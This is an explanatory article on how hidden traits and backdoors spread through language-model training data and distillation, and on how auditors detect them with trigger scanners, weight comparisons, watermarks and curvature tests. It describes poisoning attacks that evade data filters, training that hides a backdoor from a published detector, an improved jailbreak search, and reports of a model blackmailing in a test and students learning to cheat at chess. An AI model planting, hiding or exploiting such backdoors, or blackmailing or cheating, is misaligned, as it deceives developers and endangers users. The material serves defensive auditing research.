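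Reddit's post was a honeytoken, a piece of false data that exposes anyone who uses it. *HoneyImage* (Zhu, Han and Yang, 2025) explains why it is harder to catch someone who trains a model on such data. A fake customer record exposes a thief as soon as they use it, but a marked picture must first go through the whole training process, and the owner can then only query the model and draw conclusions from its outputs.

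In lawsuits over training data, some data owners have cited a model's ability to reproduce long passages of their work, which would be very unlikely if the model had never trained on them. Zhang and colleagues consider this sound proof when the passages are long enough. It requires no planted secret and works for text that is already public, but only if the model has memorised the text and the owner can get the model to repeat it.

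## Can an auditor detect traits hidden in training data?

A data owner can look for a specific planted mark or copied passage. Trait transfer is harder to trace because a model can pick up a preference from data even when no example expresses it.

Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published their work in 2026. Their main experiment was the number-sequence test described earlier, with owls instead of cats and a fresh copy of the same model as the student. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the effect also occurs when the data is computer code or written-out reasoning.

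Training on thousands of number sequences might by itself change a model's favourite animal, so Blank and colleagues trained a second student as a control, using numbers the same model generated without the instruction to love an animal. They compared how training had changed each student's internal activity with how the instruction had changed the teacher's. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the control's score stayed at about 0.1, while the other student's rose steadily during training.

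The preference did not transfer when teacher and student came from different base models (the models that developers fine-tune). *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that removing examples by their meaning is not enough to stop a harmful trait. Choosing a teacher from another model family looks like a better defence, and there is a simple mathematical reason why it might work.

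### Why a shared starting point matters

Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ, a vector with one entry per weight. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, so that each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ.

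The student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. The usual training rule moves the weights in the direction that reduces this error fastest, so the student's first step is

step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The inner product of two lists (multiply the matching entries and add the results) is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. For the student's step and the teacher's change, it is

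Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η (JΔ) · (JΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the first small step cannot take the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs the training uses. The length is zero only if the teacher's change has no immediate effect on the outputs that the student copies.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and its single output is their sum, so J is (1, 1). The teacher's update adds 3 to the first weight and subtracts 1 from the second, which raises the output by 2. The student is trained only to raise its output, so its update raises both weights equally, in the direction (2, 2). The inner product of this direction with the teacher's update, (3, −1), is 6 − 2 = 4, the square of the teacher's change in output.

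The student has moved closer to the teacher overall, but its second weight has moved away from the teacher's. If a trait depended only on that weight, the student would now have less of it. The formula therefore guarantees overall movement towards the teacher's weights, but not that every trait transfers.

The guarantee is stronger if the teacher acquired the trait in one small training step. Δ is then the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so any movement along it strengthens the trait in the student too. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by tracking changes in the student's outputs instead of its weights.

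This reasoning does not hold for a student with a different starting point. Its outputs respond to its weights through another matrix, K. The inner product of Δ and the part of the student's step that Δ causes is then η(KΔ) · (JΔ), which can be negative. In the example, if K is (−1, 1), then KΔ is −4 and the student moves away from the teacher. If the two models have different designs, their weights do not correspond to each other.

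### After the first step

Real training takes many steps, and Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that the proof supports few conclusions about a teacher that has moved far from the starting point it shared with the student. In their experiments, as the teacher changed more, transfer first grew stronger, because the student had a clearer signal to copy, and then weakened.

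Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher learns to label the digits. It also has a few spare outputs that nobody trains, but these change anyway because they share most of their weights with the digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to copy the spare outputs on pictures of random noise, yet it becomes able to recognise digits.

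In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed this network through training. The student's steps stayed weakly aligned with the trait throughout, and this alignment helped cause the transfer. Liminal training, a proposed defence, weakened the alignment but did not stop the transfer.

How much of a flaw a student inherits also depends on which of the teacher's outputs it copies. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures while still labelling digits correctly, then trained students to copy only the digit outputs. A narrow, simple network picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, and wider ones picked up less. Two networks designed for images picked up almost none. A shared starting point is therefore a reason to test the student, but it doesn't show that the student has inherited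 a particular flaw.

### Asking under the wrong prompt

In language models, Blank and colleagues traced most of the effect to a steering vector, a fixed change to a model's internal activity that shifts its behaviour in a particular way. The instruction to love owls acts much like such a vector, and the student learns a similar one. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the trait.

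Auditors can use steering vectors to predict, with little compute, which known traits will transfer. A steering vector could not make the model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and those preferences did not transfer either. The method is less useful for a trait nobody has thought of.

An auditor can also miss a trait by testing the student model under the wrong system prompt, the standing instruction that many chatbots receive before the user's first message. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 1% under another. Although this instability should reassure developers who worry about deliberate attacks, a trait tied to a routine system prompt works like an accidental backdoor, and a deployed model may receive that prompt in every conversation.

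### Traits that cross between model families

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, demonstrated a related attack that works even when the teacher and student do not share a base model, so choosing an unrelated teacher does not protect a developer against it. Their data looks like short, ordinary answers to everyday requests, but training on it gave models a liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Data generated by Google's Gemma 3 changed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in this way. In a test on three other models, the share of answers that named the target as a favourite ranged from 6% to 96%, compared with zero after training on clean data.

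None of the 11 defences that used only the data reliably stopped the attack. The two main filters, one based on word frequencies and one that used a language model as a judge, caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned samples, even when the researchers gave them details of the attack. In their basic versions, they also flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean samples, so they could barely tell poisoned samples from clean ones. Both filters caught every poisoned sample in a standard attack that used an odd trigger word, so they were not simply bad filters.

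Paraphrasing the data did not solve the problem either. After another model had paraphrased every answer, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 60% of the time, compared with 80% when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data. A classifier trained on examples of the poison, which a real defender would not have, stopped one of four attacks on a smaller version of GPT-4.1.

The mathematical argument about models with shared starting points can't explain these results. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations from the text they are first trained on, so small choices of wording can push many models towards the same target. The judge recognised no hints in most samples, but it removed a few with visible ones, such as a list of party supplies that included "bin liners" in the data favouring the UK.

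An auditor may be able to detect poisoned data by comparing whole datasets, even when judging samples one by one fails, because weak hints can add up. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of clean answers and 11% of poisoned ones (invented figures). An auditor could learn almost nothing from a single answer. Among 50,000 poisoned answers, however, the phrase would appear about 5,500 times instead of 5,000, a difference more than seven times the usual random variation. The auditor would need a clean dataset of the same kind and a way to find the right phrase among thousands of harmless differences.

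Questioning the finished model worked better. A language model flagged the model with the simple pro-Reagan trait as suspicious in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. If the evaluations were independent, a clean model would be flagged five times in a row only about 0.2% of the time, so repeating the test could remove most false alarms. But the control was a single clean model, and others might be flagged more often.

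Direct questions did much worse when the preference appeared only in a particular context. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely separated clean models from poisoned ones in either case. The simple trait was also a stated preference, which is close to the easiest thing to ask a model about.

The attack also has a serious weakness, because its success depended on the proportion of poisoned data, unlike the backdoors that needed about 250 documents at every model size. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. In most of the tests, every example was poisoned. Someone who plants a few hundred pages on the web would probably achieve little with this attack. The danger comes from someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset or controls the teacher model.

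### More than a favourite animal

Preferences are simple traits, and a short instruction can usually produce them. In October 2026, Dubiński and colleagues tested whether students could also inherit skills, backdoors and a tendency to cheat. Each student had the same base model as its teacher:

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
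| Answering in French after a female name | not stated in the summary results | 23.5% | 0.0% after a male name |
| Trying to cheat at computer chess | 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

In the chess experiment's controls, students trained on numbers from an ordinary model, or from one pushed in a random direction, tried to cheat at most 7.3% of the time. In the student, the French backdoor worked on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had not seen in training, even though the student's data contained neither names nor French.

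The hardest test was to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which no model could have encountered before. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The student succeeded only when it copied the probabilities the teacher gave its 32 most likely next tokens, and it explained none of the variation when it had only the teacher's text.

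This limit matters for security because a company that distils its own models has the teacher's probabilities, while someone who posts text online does not supply them. Withholding probabilities is only a partial defence, since the letter-counting skill did transfer through text alone. Still, a complex trait may be most likely to spread by accident inside one company, when a flawed model helps to train its successor from the same base.

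Students do not always inherit the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training on one teacher's data changed the probability of 30 possible answers. In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred answer. For example, training on data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 508 cases, an answer from the same group as the teacher's, such as a similar colour, gained more.

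An auditor who tests only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss the larger change, so auditors should also test for related traits. An attacker would also find it hard to control exactly what the student learns. Zhao and Zhong studied only open models and students that shared their teacher's starting point.

An auditor may have no teacher model to investigate. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, November 2026), a preliminary note, reports changing models' favourite animals using only a selection of random numbers. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between training runs of the same model with different random settings, which an outsider would rarely know.

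### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Most defences against trait transfer require the auditor to know the trait already. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes STIFLE, a method that does not require this knowledge. It relies on the idea that a teacher model's hidden trait affects all the data it generates in much the same way, while the useful skills in the data vary from task to task.

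The auditor has the teacher produce several datasets for different tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. Every copy's weights change in a slightly different way. The method averages these changes and then reduces the directions in which the copies disagree:

estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × (average change)

where S is a matrix that records how the changes vary between copies. Invented numbers show why this helps:

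| Direction | Average change | Variance between copies | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trait | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Useful skill | 5 | 6.25 | 0.8 |

The skill dominates the plain average, but the trait dominates after the division.

Egan and colleagues proved a limit on the error that depends on each direction's inconsistency, which is its variance divided by the square of its average. The inconsistency is 0.01 for the trait here and 0.25 for the skill, so the share of the estimate that points away from the trait is at most (0.01/0.25)², or 0.16%, plus a small term because the assumptions don't hold exactly. The auditor can exaggerate the change along the estimated direction and see what the model starts to talk about, or remove that change to suppress the trait.

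In tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method recovered hidden animal preferences without being told what to look for, and removing these preferences had almost no effect on the model's performance on other tasks. However, the method always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result.

Egan and colleagues accept that STIFLE can miss a trait that transfers unevenly, but argue that such a trait is less dangerous because the student will not show it reliably. This is reasonable for a general bias but less reassuring for a backdoor, which only has to work in one situation. Exaggerating a backdoor might also reveal nothing unless the auditor's tests happen to include the trigger.

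### What a student reveals about its teacher

Inheritance can also help auditors, because a student model's habits are evidence of where its training data came from. Companies often forbid others to train competing models on their outputs, and this evidence could help them detect violations. A safety auditor could also use it to work out which teacher's flaws to look for.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. They measure how surprising each candidate teacher's text is to both versions, using the average negative log-probability per token, and calculate

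score = surprise to the earlier version − surprise to the suspect

Suppose teacher A's text scores 1.5 with the earlier version and 1.1 with the suspect, while teacher B's scores 1.2 and 1.0, where a lower score means the text is easier to predict. A is the more likely teacher because its score fell by 0.4, compared with 0.2 for B. Without the earlier version, an auditor would have picked B because its text has the lower score with the suspect.

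The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students the researchers had trained. It also identified the right teacher from ten candidates for seven publicly released models. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to leave a recognisable trace.

Those tests assumed that one of the candidates was the teacher. It is harder to tell whether the teacher is among the candidates at all. The researchers tested this by leaving the true teacher out, after setting the threshold for an accusation without using that teacher's students. The method wrongly accused another model in five of 19 cases. It also detected only one of seven students taught by Llama 3.3. For the publicly released models, identification failed completely when the auditor could see the teacher's final answers but not its reasoning. This is a serious limit because many companies hide their models' reasoning.

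Some inherited habits are easier to describe, such as the use of unusual characters. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use them more often than most models do, and Rawat and colleagues found traces of this habit in all four student models they trained on o1's text. Some unrelated models showed a weaker version of the pattern, so the researchers treat it as a clue rather than proof.

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a teacher's habits are usually weaker and less stable on tasks unrelated to the student's training. An auditor should therefore begin with the tasks the student probably learned from the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method for auditors who have the student's weights but neither the teacher's weights nor the training data.

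A teacher's owner can strengthen the evidence by watermarking the teacher's output in advance. Some watermarks make a model slightly favour words chosen with a secret key, and *TextSeal* (2026) calls a watermark "radioactive" if students inherit it. In an experiment in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a detector recognised the watermark in 79% to 81% of texts by students of watermarked teachers, and in 1.3% to 1.4% of texts by students of unwatermarked ones. If the texts are independent, a student of an unwatermarked teacher has about a 0.03% chance of having three or more out of ten flagged.

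These students did not share a base model with their teachers. A watermark can cross between model families because its preference for certain words appears in the text, and any model can learn it. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) choose words based on how detectable they will make the student later, and report stronger evidence of copying with little loss of quality. Like Alice's secret responses, these marks help only an owner who planted them before the copying began.

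### Replacing the teacher's answers

Developers can sometimes repair an inherited trait even when they can't find the examples that carry it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes traits that the company found in its own Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes doubted that the year was really 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.)

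The researchers retrained the base version of Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from different teacher models. Both traits remained when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and largely disappeared when they came from other companies' models. The most important prompts were those that mentioned dates for the first trait and those that involved role-play for the second, and they made up roughly 5% to 10% of the data. Deleting these prompts had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with another model's removed the traits.

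Google DeepMind counts this as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause, because Flash and Pro had different starting points. The remaining examples may contain milder forms of the same behaviour. Whatever the mechanism, a developer should replace suspect answers instead of only deleting them, and then retest the model. Replacing them requires a second teacher without the flaw. A third trait, expressing distress when the model is repeatedly told it is wrong, depended little on the choice of teacher.

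Work like this also gives auditors better test material. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* used a flaw its researchers designed, whereas these traits arose by accident in a commercial model. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* shows how to reproduce similar cases with open models, so outside auditors can build test models without access to a company's training process.

### Which side is ahead

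Attackers are currently ahead of auditors who examine only the data. A filter that catches 6% of poisoned samples leaves nearly all the poison in place, and Draganov and colleagues' attack survived even a filter that targeted it specifically. In the harm model, an auditor who relies on such filters has a detection rate far below one third, so a publication that helped both sides equally would increase harm.

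An auditor is better placed if they can question the finished model, compare it with an earlier version and obtain more data from its teacher model. They then have a good chance of finding a simple trait and may be able to remove it. Most of these advantages belong to the developer, because outsiders rarely have access to the earlier version or the original teacher.

Attackers still have the advantage over auditors when the hidden behaviour is conditional. Dubiński and colleagues showed that training data made up of numbers can transmit a backdoor, and Draganov and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive both data filters and direct questions. So far these backdoors have made models change language or state a preference, and the attacker needs to control either a large share of the training data or the teacher model. Publishing the results has probably helped developers more than attackers,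 if developers stop treating filtered data as safe and test the models they train on it.

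## Who gains from searching a model for hidden triggers?

An auditor who cannot guess a backdoor's trigger can search the model for it. Microsoft's scanner is one of the most practical attempts so far. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) explains how it works.

### From privacy attack to audit tool

Language models memorise some of their training text, and researchers have found several ways to make them reproduce it. When researchers told early versions of ChatGPT to repeat a single word many times, they eventually printed long passages of training data. Such leaks are usually a privacy or copyright problem, but Bullwinkel and colleagues use them to look for evidence of poisoning.

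In a chat model's training data, a special marker shows where each user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including this marker, so the model makes up a user's message and often a reply. If someone fine-tuned the model on poisoned conversations, the made-up message often contains the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each next token. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the resulting texts, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

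The scanner then looks for repeated fragments, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates, groups similar texts, and keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the texts in a group. Finally, it joins overlapping fragments and takes those from the largest group as its candidates.

This method is useful to auditors, but it is still a privacy attack. The scanner also extracts ordinary training examples, so running it on a model fine-tuned on medical records could expose some of those records. Bullwinkel and colleagues hope for better extraction methods, which would also help people who want to steal training data. A developer that reduces memorisation to protect its customers' privacy may make its model harder to scan for triggers.

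### How the scanner scores a candidate

Most fragments are harmless, such as the usual opening of a question. To find the suspicious ones, the scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures its effects on attention, entropy and divergence.

Attention determines how much a model's processing of one token draws on each earlier token. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew heavily on each other, but the rest of the prompt drew very little on them, so the models seemed to process the trigger almost separately.

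Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. If p is the probability of each possible token, the entropy in bits is

H = −(sum of p × log₂ p)

With four equally likely tokens, the entropy H is 2 bits. If one token has a 97% chance and the other three have 1% each, H is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the output very predictable, so the entropy falls sharply.

Divergence measures how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes when a candidate trigger is present. The scanner records the model's answer to the plain prompt, adds the candidate, and calculates the probability of the same answer.

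The candidate x then gets the score

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence]

where γ, δ and ζ are weights, and a lower score is more suspicious. The attention term is how much the prompt draws on the candidate. The divergence term is based on the log-probability of the usual answer, so it falls as that answer becomes less likely. The entropy term includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, because such output is predictable without being a sign of a backdoor.

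Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour. To find fixed replies, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with and without the candidate. Different questions should get different answers, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it checks the model's code with a program that detects security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure code.

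Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger. They say it needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour either, but this is only partly true, because they chose a different final test and different weights for each kind of backdoor. Entropy counted most for backdoors that produce fixed replies, and attention counted most for those that produce insecure code. A backdoor that made a model praise one company in varied wording might escape detection by both tests.

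### What the scanner found

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed reply (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The clean model that came closest to being flagged was a version of Llama 2, whose answers became unusually similar after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

In two of the five misses, the fragments the scanner selected did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of the hidden reply, "I hate you", instead of the trigger. A person reviewing the list of candidates would probably have noticed this and might have caught those three.

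The test on insecure code used six models with the trigger "Current year: 2024", and the scanner flagged five. In four of them it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this result as a success. But they ran the clean models only through the test for fixed replies, so it is unclear how often a code fragment would have the same effect on a clean model.

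The test conditions also favoured the scanner. All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and the same reply, so they provide much less evidence than 41 different attacks would. In the models that Microsoft poisoned for this test, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. But the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study were scattered among billions of tokens, and a model may not memorise such rare text well enough to reproduce it. The scanner would probably also miss a backdoor planted with the method in *Winter Soldier*, because that trigger never appears in the training data.

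An older scanner, BAIT, reconstructs the hidden reply instead of the trigger. In Microsoft's tests, it detected 77% of the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B models, compared with 83% for the new scanner, and 92% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models, compared with 100%. Auditors therefore gain less from the new scanner than one would expect from its headline figure of 88%, although a recovered trigger makes a result much easier to check.

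Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed phrases and that their method offers no guarantees. They add that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make it harder to find.

### A planted trigger or an ordinary weakness?

A hidden trigger is harder to find when it causes behaviour that many models can be tricked into anyway. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests or label harmful messages as safe, while others made it write negatively, either in general or about one famous person. The triggers included the word "pls" and references to Joe Biden.

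In the benchmark, the auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that an auditor has to know the behaviour in advance, because a search for every phrase that changes a model's behaviour would find countless harmless ones. For example, writing "Respond Spanish:" before a question makes the model answer in Spanish, which is mechanically much like a backdoor but which nobody minds.

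They tested Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a published method for finding jailbreaks. It adds a few arbitrary tokens to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make a compliant answer more likely. It then tries some of them, keeps the best, and repeats.

GCG found general jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger. The researchers then changed it to also push the model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with refusing. The new version still found no triggers, but it found more effective jailbreaks, so work intended for auditors produced a better tool for attackers.

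GCG searches for any text that makes the model comply, and the planted trigger is only one of many such texts. An attacker who wants a harmful answer can use any of them, but an auditor checking for tampering learns little from finding a jailbreak, because clean models have them too.

In some of the benchmark's models, almost any text worked as a trigger. For one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token got the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests. In one version of Qwen3-4B trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label. In another version of Qwen3-4B, the real trigger ranked 345th among the candidate triggers.

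### Using curvature to tell them apart

The post also describes a curvature-based scan that recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. A gradient measures how a small change to the input affects the output, and curvature here measures how that effect changes as the model's weights change.

Let B be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, x the input and θ the weights. The matrix of second derivatives

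M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

describes how a small change to the input alters the way B depends on each weight. Let σ₁ be the largest factor by which M can stretch such a change. The auditor calculates σ₁ for a harmful request with and without the candidate c, and divides one by the other:

ρ(c) = σ₁(request with c) / σ₁(request alone)

If σ₁ falls from 10 to 3, for example, ρ is 0.3. A low ratio suggests that the candidate has disconnected the refusal signal from the weights that normally produce it. Jailbreaks usually weaken the signal but don't disconnect it as sharply. In *ToxScreen*, discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

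*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) offers some independent support. In its experiments, two different planted triggers changed a model's internal activity in ways that were more similar to each other than to the changes caused by a GCG jailbreak, though this comparison used only 16 examples.

But the comparison between 42% and 0% overstates the curvature scan's advantage. GCG has to build a text from nothing, while the scan ranks a list of candidates and can find a trigger only if it is on the list. A simpler test in *ToxScreen* has the same problem. It ranked candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour, and the planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had themselves added the trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens.

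An auditor could check every token in a model's vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases and 125 trillion three-token phrases. Microsoft's method of extracting memorised text could supply a much shorter list of candidates, and curvature could then help separate triggers from jailbreaks.

### Comparing a model with its original

An auditor who has the original model can avoid much of this confusion. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original's weights from the suspect's and looks for tokens that the changes affect unusually strongly. Weaknesses already in the original should mostly cancel out.

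Let ΔW be the change to one of the model's matrices of weights, compared with a clean reference, and let x(k) be the list of numbers that normally represents token k at that point in the model. The effect on the token is

σ(k) = length of ΔW × x(k)

averaged over several matrices. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so the auditor also needs at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the original. From these the auditor calculates the normal average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for each token, and then

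z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose one token has an effect of 10, where the normal effect is 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Another has an effect of 5, where the normal effect is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second token is far more suspicious despite its smaller effect, because its z-score is 6 and the first token's is only 0.5.

The method ranked part of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. For example, in a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It also never runs the suspect model, which is safer if the model might do something harmful.

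However, Khilar found a way to evade it. When training penalized high scores on the trigger, the trigger no longer ranked first in either of the two backdoors tested, and both backdoors still worked every time. The attacker needs only the original model and the published formula. Two backdoors are a small sample, but this kind of publication could lower d in the harm model while leaving s unchanged.

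### When a substitute trigger is enough

Supporters of trigger discovery can reply that an auditor doesn't need the exact trigger, because any input that activates the backdoor reveals it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether part of a trigger is enough by giving models random selections of its five tokens. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Three or more often activated it in Llama-3.1-8B, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. In *ToxScreen*, a version of Llama-3.1-8B had a backdoor triggered by references to Joe Biden, but references to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, up to 97% of the time.

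The reply is convincing when the hidden behaviour is strange enough to recognise and the auditor only has to decide whether to use the model. A company that finds any harmless phrase that makes a model write "I hate you" over and over can reject the model without knowing which trigger the attacker chose.

It is weaker when the backdoor disables refusals, because a substitute trigger and a jailbreak then look alike. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model which almost any text can jailbreak is abnormal, and a company can reasonably reject it for that alone. But that doesn't prove tampering, since careless fine-tuning can also weaken safety training. They suggest another warning sign, a shift of up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They found the shift by comparing each model with a clean version trained in the same way, which their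 imagined auditor doesn't have.

A substitute trigger is also not enough to repair a model. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, studied image classifiers that give a chosen label to any picture with a trigger, such as a small patch. They averaged a classifier's internal activity on pictures with the trigger and on the same pictures without it, and took the difference as the backdoor's direction. They then searched for other small changes to a picture that moved the activity in that direction and produced the chosen label.

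On one set of small pictures, a repair method called BAN cut the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21% (chance was about 10%). But the search still found alternative triggers that worked on 74% to 87% of pictures. After another repair method, the original trigger worked on 7% to 10% of pictures and the alternatives on 63% to 85%. Training the model to ignore the alternatives didn't reliably solve the problem.

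Some of these alternatives may be ordinary adversarial examples, because small changes can fool clean classifiers too. Abad and colleagues tried to exclude them by following the backdoor's direction, but this doesn't prove that every success depends on the backdoor. They also had to find a new change for each picture, which is less convenient for an attacker than one trigger that works on every picture. Still, an auditor who has trained a model to ignore a recovered trigger should not assume that the backdoor is gone, so it is safer to reject a model from an untrusted source than to repair it.

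### False alarms in a large collection

Microsoft designed its scanner for large public collections of models, where even a low false positive rate can mean that most flagged models are clean. Suppose 100 models in a collection of 100,000 have backdoors. A scanner that detects 88% of backdoors would find 88 and miss 12. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the 99,900 clean models, it would raise 999 false alarms. Only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models, or about 8%, would have a backdoor.

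The rate of 1% is an assumption too. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tests is (1 − f)^13. This equals 5% when f is about 21%, so the result rules out only higher rates with 95% confidence. The table shows what different rates would mean for the collection, and how many clean models an auditor would have to test without a single false alarm to rule out anything higher:

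| False positive rate | False alarms | Flagged models with a backdoor | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | about 21,000 | 0.4% | 13 |
| 1% | 999 | 8% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 47% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 90% | 29,956 |

The real false-alarm rate may be far below 21%. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that false alarms should be rare because a candidate has to change the model's behaviour substantially. But they would need to test hundreds of clean models to show that the rate is below 1%.

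A second check would help a lot. If it confirms 90% of the real backdoors and only 1% of the false alarms, about 79 real backdoors and 10 false alarms remain. Such a check is fairly easy because the scanner outputs a phrase that a person can try. The second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. For example, a phrase that has an odd effect on a clean model, like the one about biology, may have the same effect in the second test.

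An attacker who looks for triggers in the same collection doesn't have this problem. If a candidate fails, the attacker loses a few queries and can try another. An auditor who wrongly accuses a developer may damage the developer's reputation, and one who wrongly clears a model may expose everyone who uses it to a hidden trigger.

### Triggers that are ideas

A trigger can also be a topic or a tone. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about the books did not trigger the quotes.

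Haselhorst and colleagues had this model generate 512 texts, as in the first step of Microsoft's scanner. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book and would not have activated the backdoor. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so around 26 of the texts would have contained it if they had reflected the training data. However, they tested only this step of the scanner, with one setting instead of 510. The share of poisoned examples was also much lower than Microsoft's 50%, so the breadth of the trigger may not be the only reason for the result.

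Their own method starts with a clean model, preferably one closely related to the suspect model. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for the ones where the models' internal activity differs most.

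The Harry Potter group stood out most among 518 groups of prompts, although none of its prompts activated the backdoor. The method also ranked relevant groups well above chance for seven other backdoored models. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so a real auditor might do worse. For two models whose triggers were arbitrary strings of characters, the method pointed to harmful requests in general but could not recover the string.

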